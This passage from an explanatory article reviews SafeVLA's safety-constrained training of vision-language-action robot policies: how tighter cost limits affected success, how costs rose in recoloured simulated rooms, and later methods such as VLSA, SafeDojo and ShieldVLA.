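Tightening the limit from 50% to 20% cut cost by two thirds and barely reduced success. Tightening it again cut cost much less and lowered success by more than four percentage points, to FLaRe's level. Most violations on this task were therefore unnecessary, and stricter limits noticeably reduced success only after the robot had stopped committing them. FLaRe also succeeded less often in high-cost episodes, which is consistent with many collisions happening when the robot was lost or stuck.

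### When the room looks different

The 2025 preprint did not test SafeVLA on a physical robot, but Zhang and colleagues did change the simulated rooms, which gives a limited idea of how transfer to a physical robot might affect the policy. On the finding task, the limit of 20% corresponds to a total cost of about 2.5. SafeVLA's average cost was 1.9 in ordinary rooms and 3.1 in rooms with different colours. A change in the rooms' appearance can therefore push a policy over its limit even when the simulator's physics stays the same.

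The fetching task was more sensitive to the colour changes, which raised its average cost from 9.0 to 15.3. This also limits Zhang and colleagues' claim that SafeVLA reduced the worst cost in a test set from 358 to 10 and eliminated high-risk behaviour. With an average of 15.3, some fetching episodes in recoloured rooms must have had costs above 10.

The cost signals also stay the same whatever the instruction. If someone asks for a book at the bottom of a pile, the robot may have to move the other books, yet moving each one could count as a violation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that safety rules may need to depend on the instruction. They also expect real robots to need external protection, such as physical barriers or filters.

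### Later methods for these models

*VLSA* (2025) adds such a filter, a barrier function that checks a model's actions while the robot runs and needs no further training. It criticises SafeVLA for treating safety as a soft objective and not enforcing the safety boundary after training. The filter addresses this problem, but Cosner and colleagues' experiments suggest that its margins would still need careful tuning.

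*SafeDojo* (2026) instead changes the training, using a model that predicts future video images and the safety costs of each possible action. The robot can then learn from predicted accidents, but it may learn the wrong behavior if the predictions are inaccurate.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) replaces the Lagrangian trade-off with an estimate of whether the robot can still avoid a violation from its current state. Training improves task reward while the robot can do so, and concentrates on recovery near unsafe states. Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, the method reduced safety cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points. If these results hold up, SafeVLA was well below the Pareto frontier on those tasks.

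ShieldVLA also gets its safety labels from a vision-language model that scores images against written criteria. This could help where a simulator supplies no cost signal, but it means that ShieldVLA differs from SafeVLA in both its labels and its training rule. The reported cost reductions, 84% for SafeVLA and 57% for ShieldVLA, come from different sets of tasks, so we cannot multiply them to estimate the total progress since FLaRe. A shared benchmark such as *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), which measures the gap between success and safety, could make such comparisons fairer if researchers also report how much tuning and training each method received.
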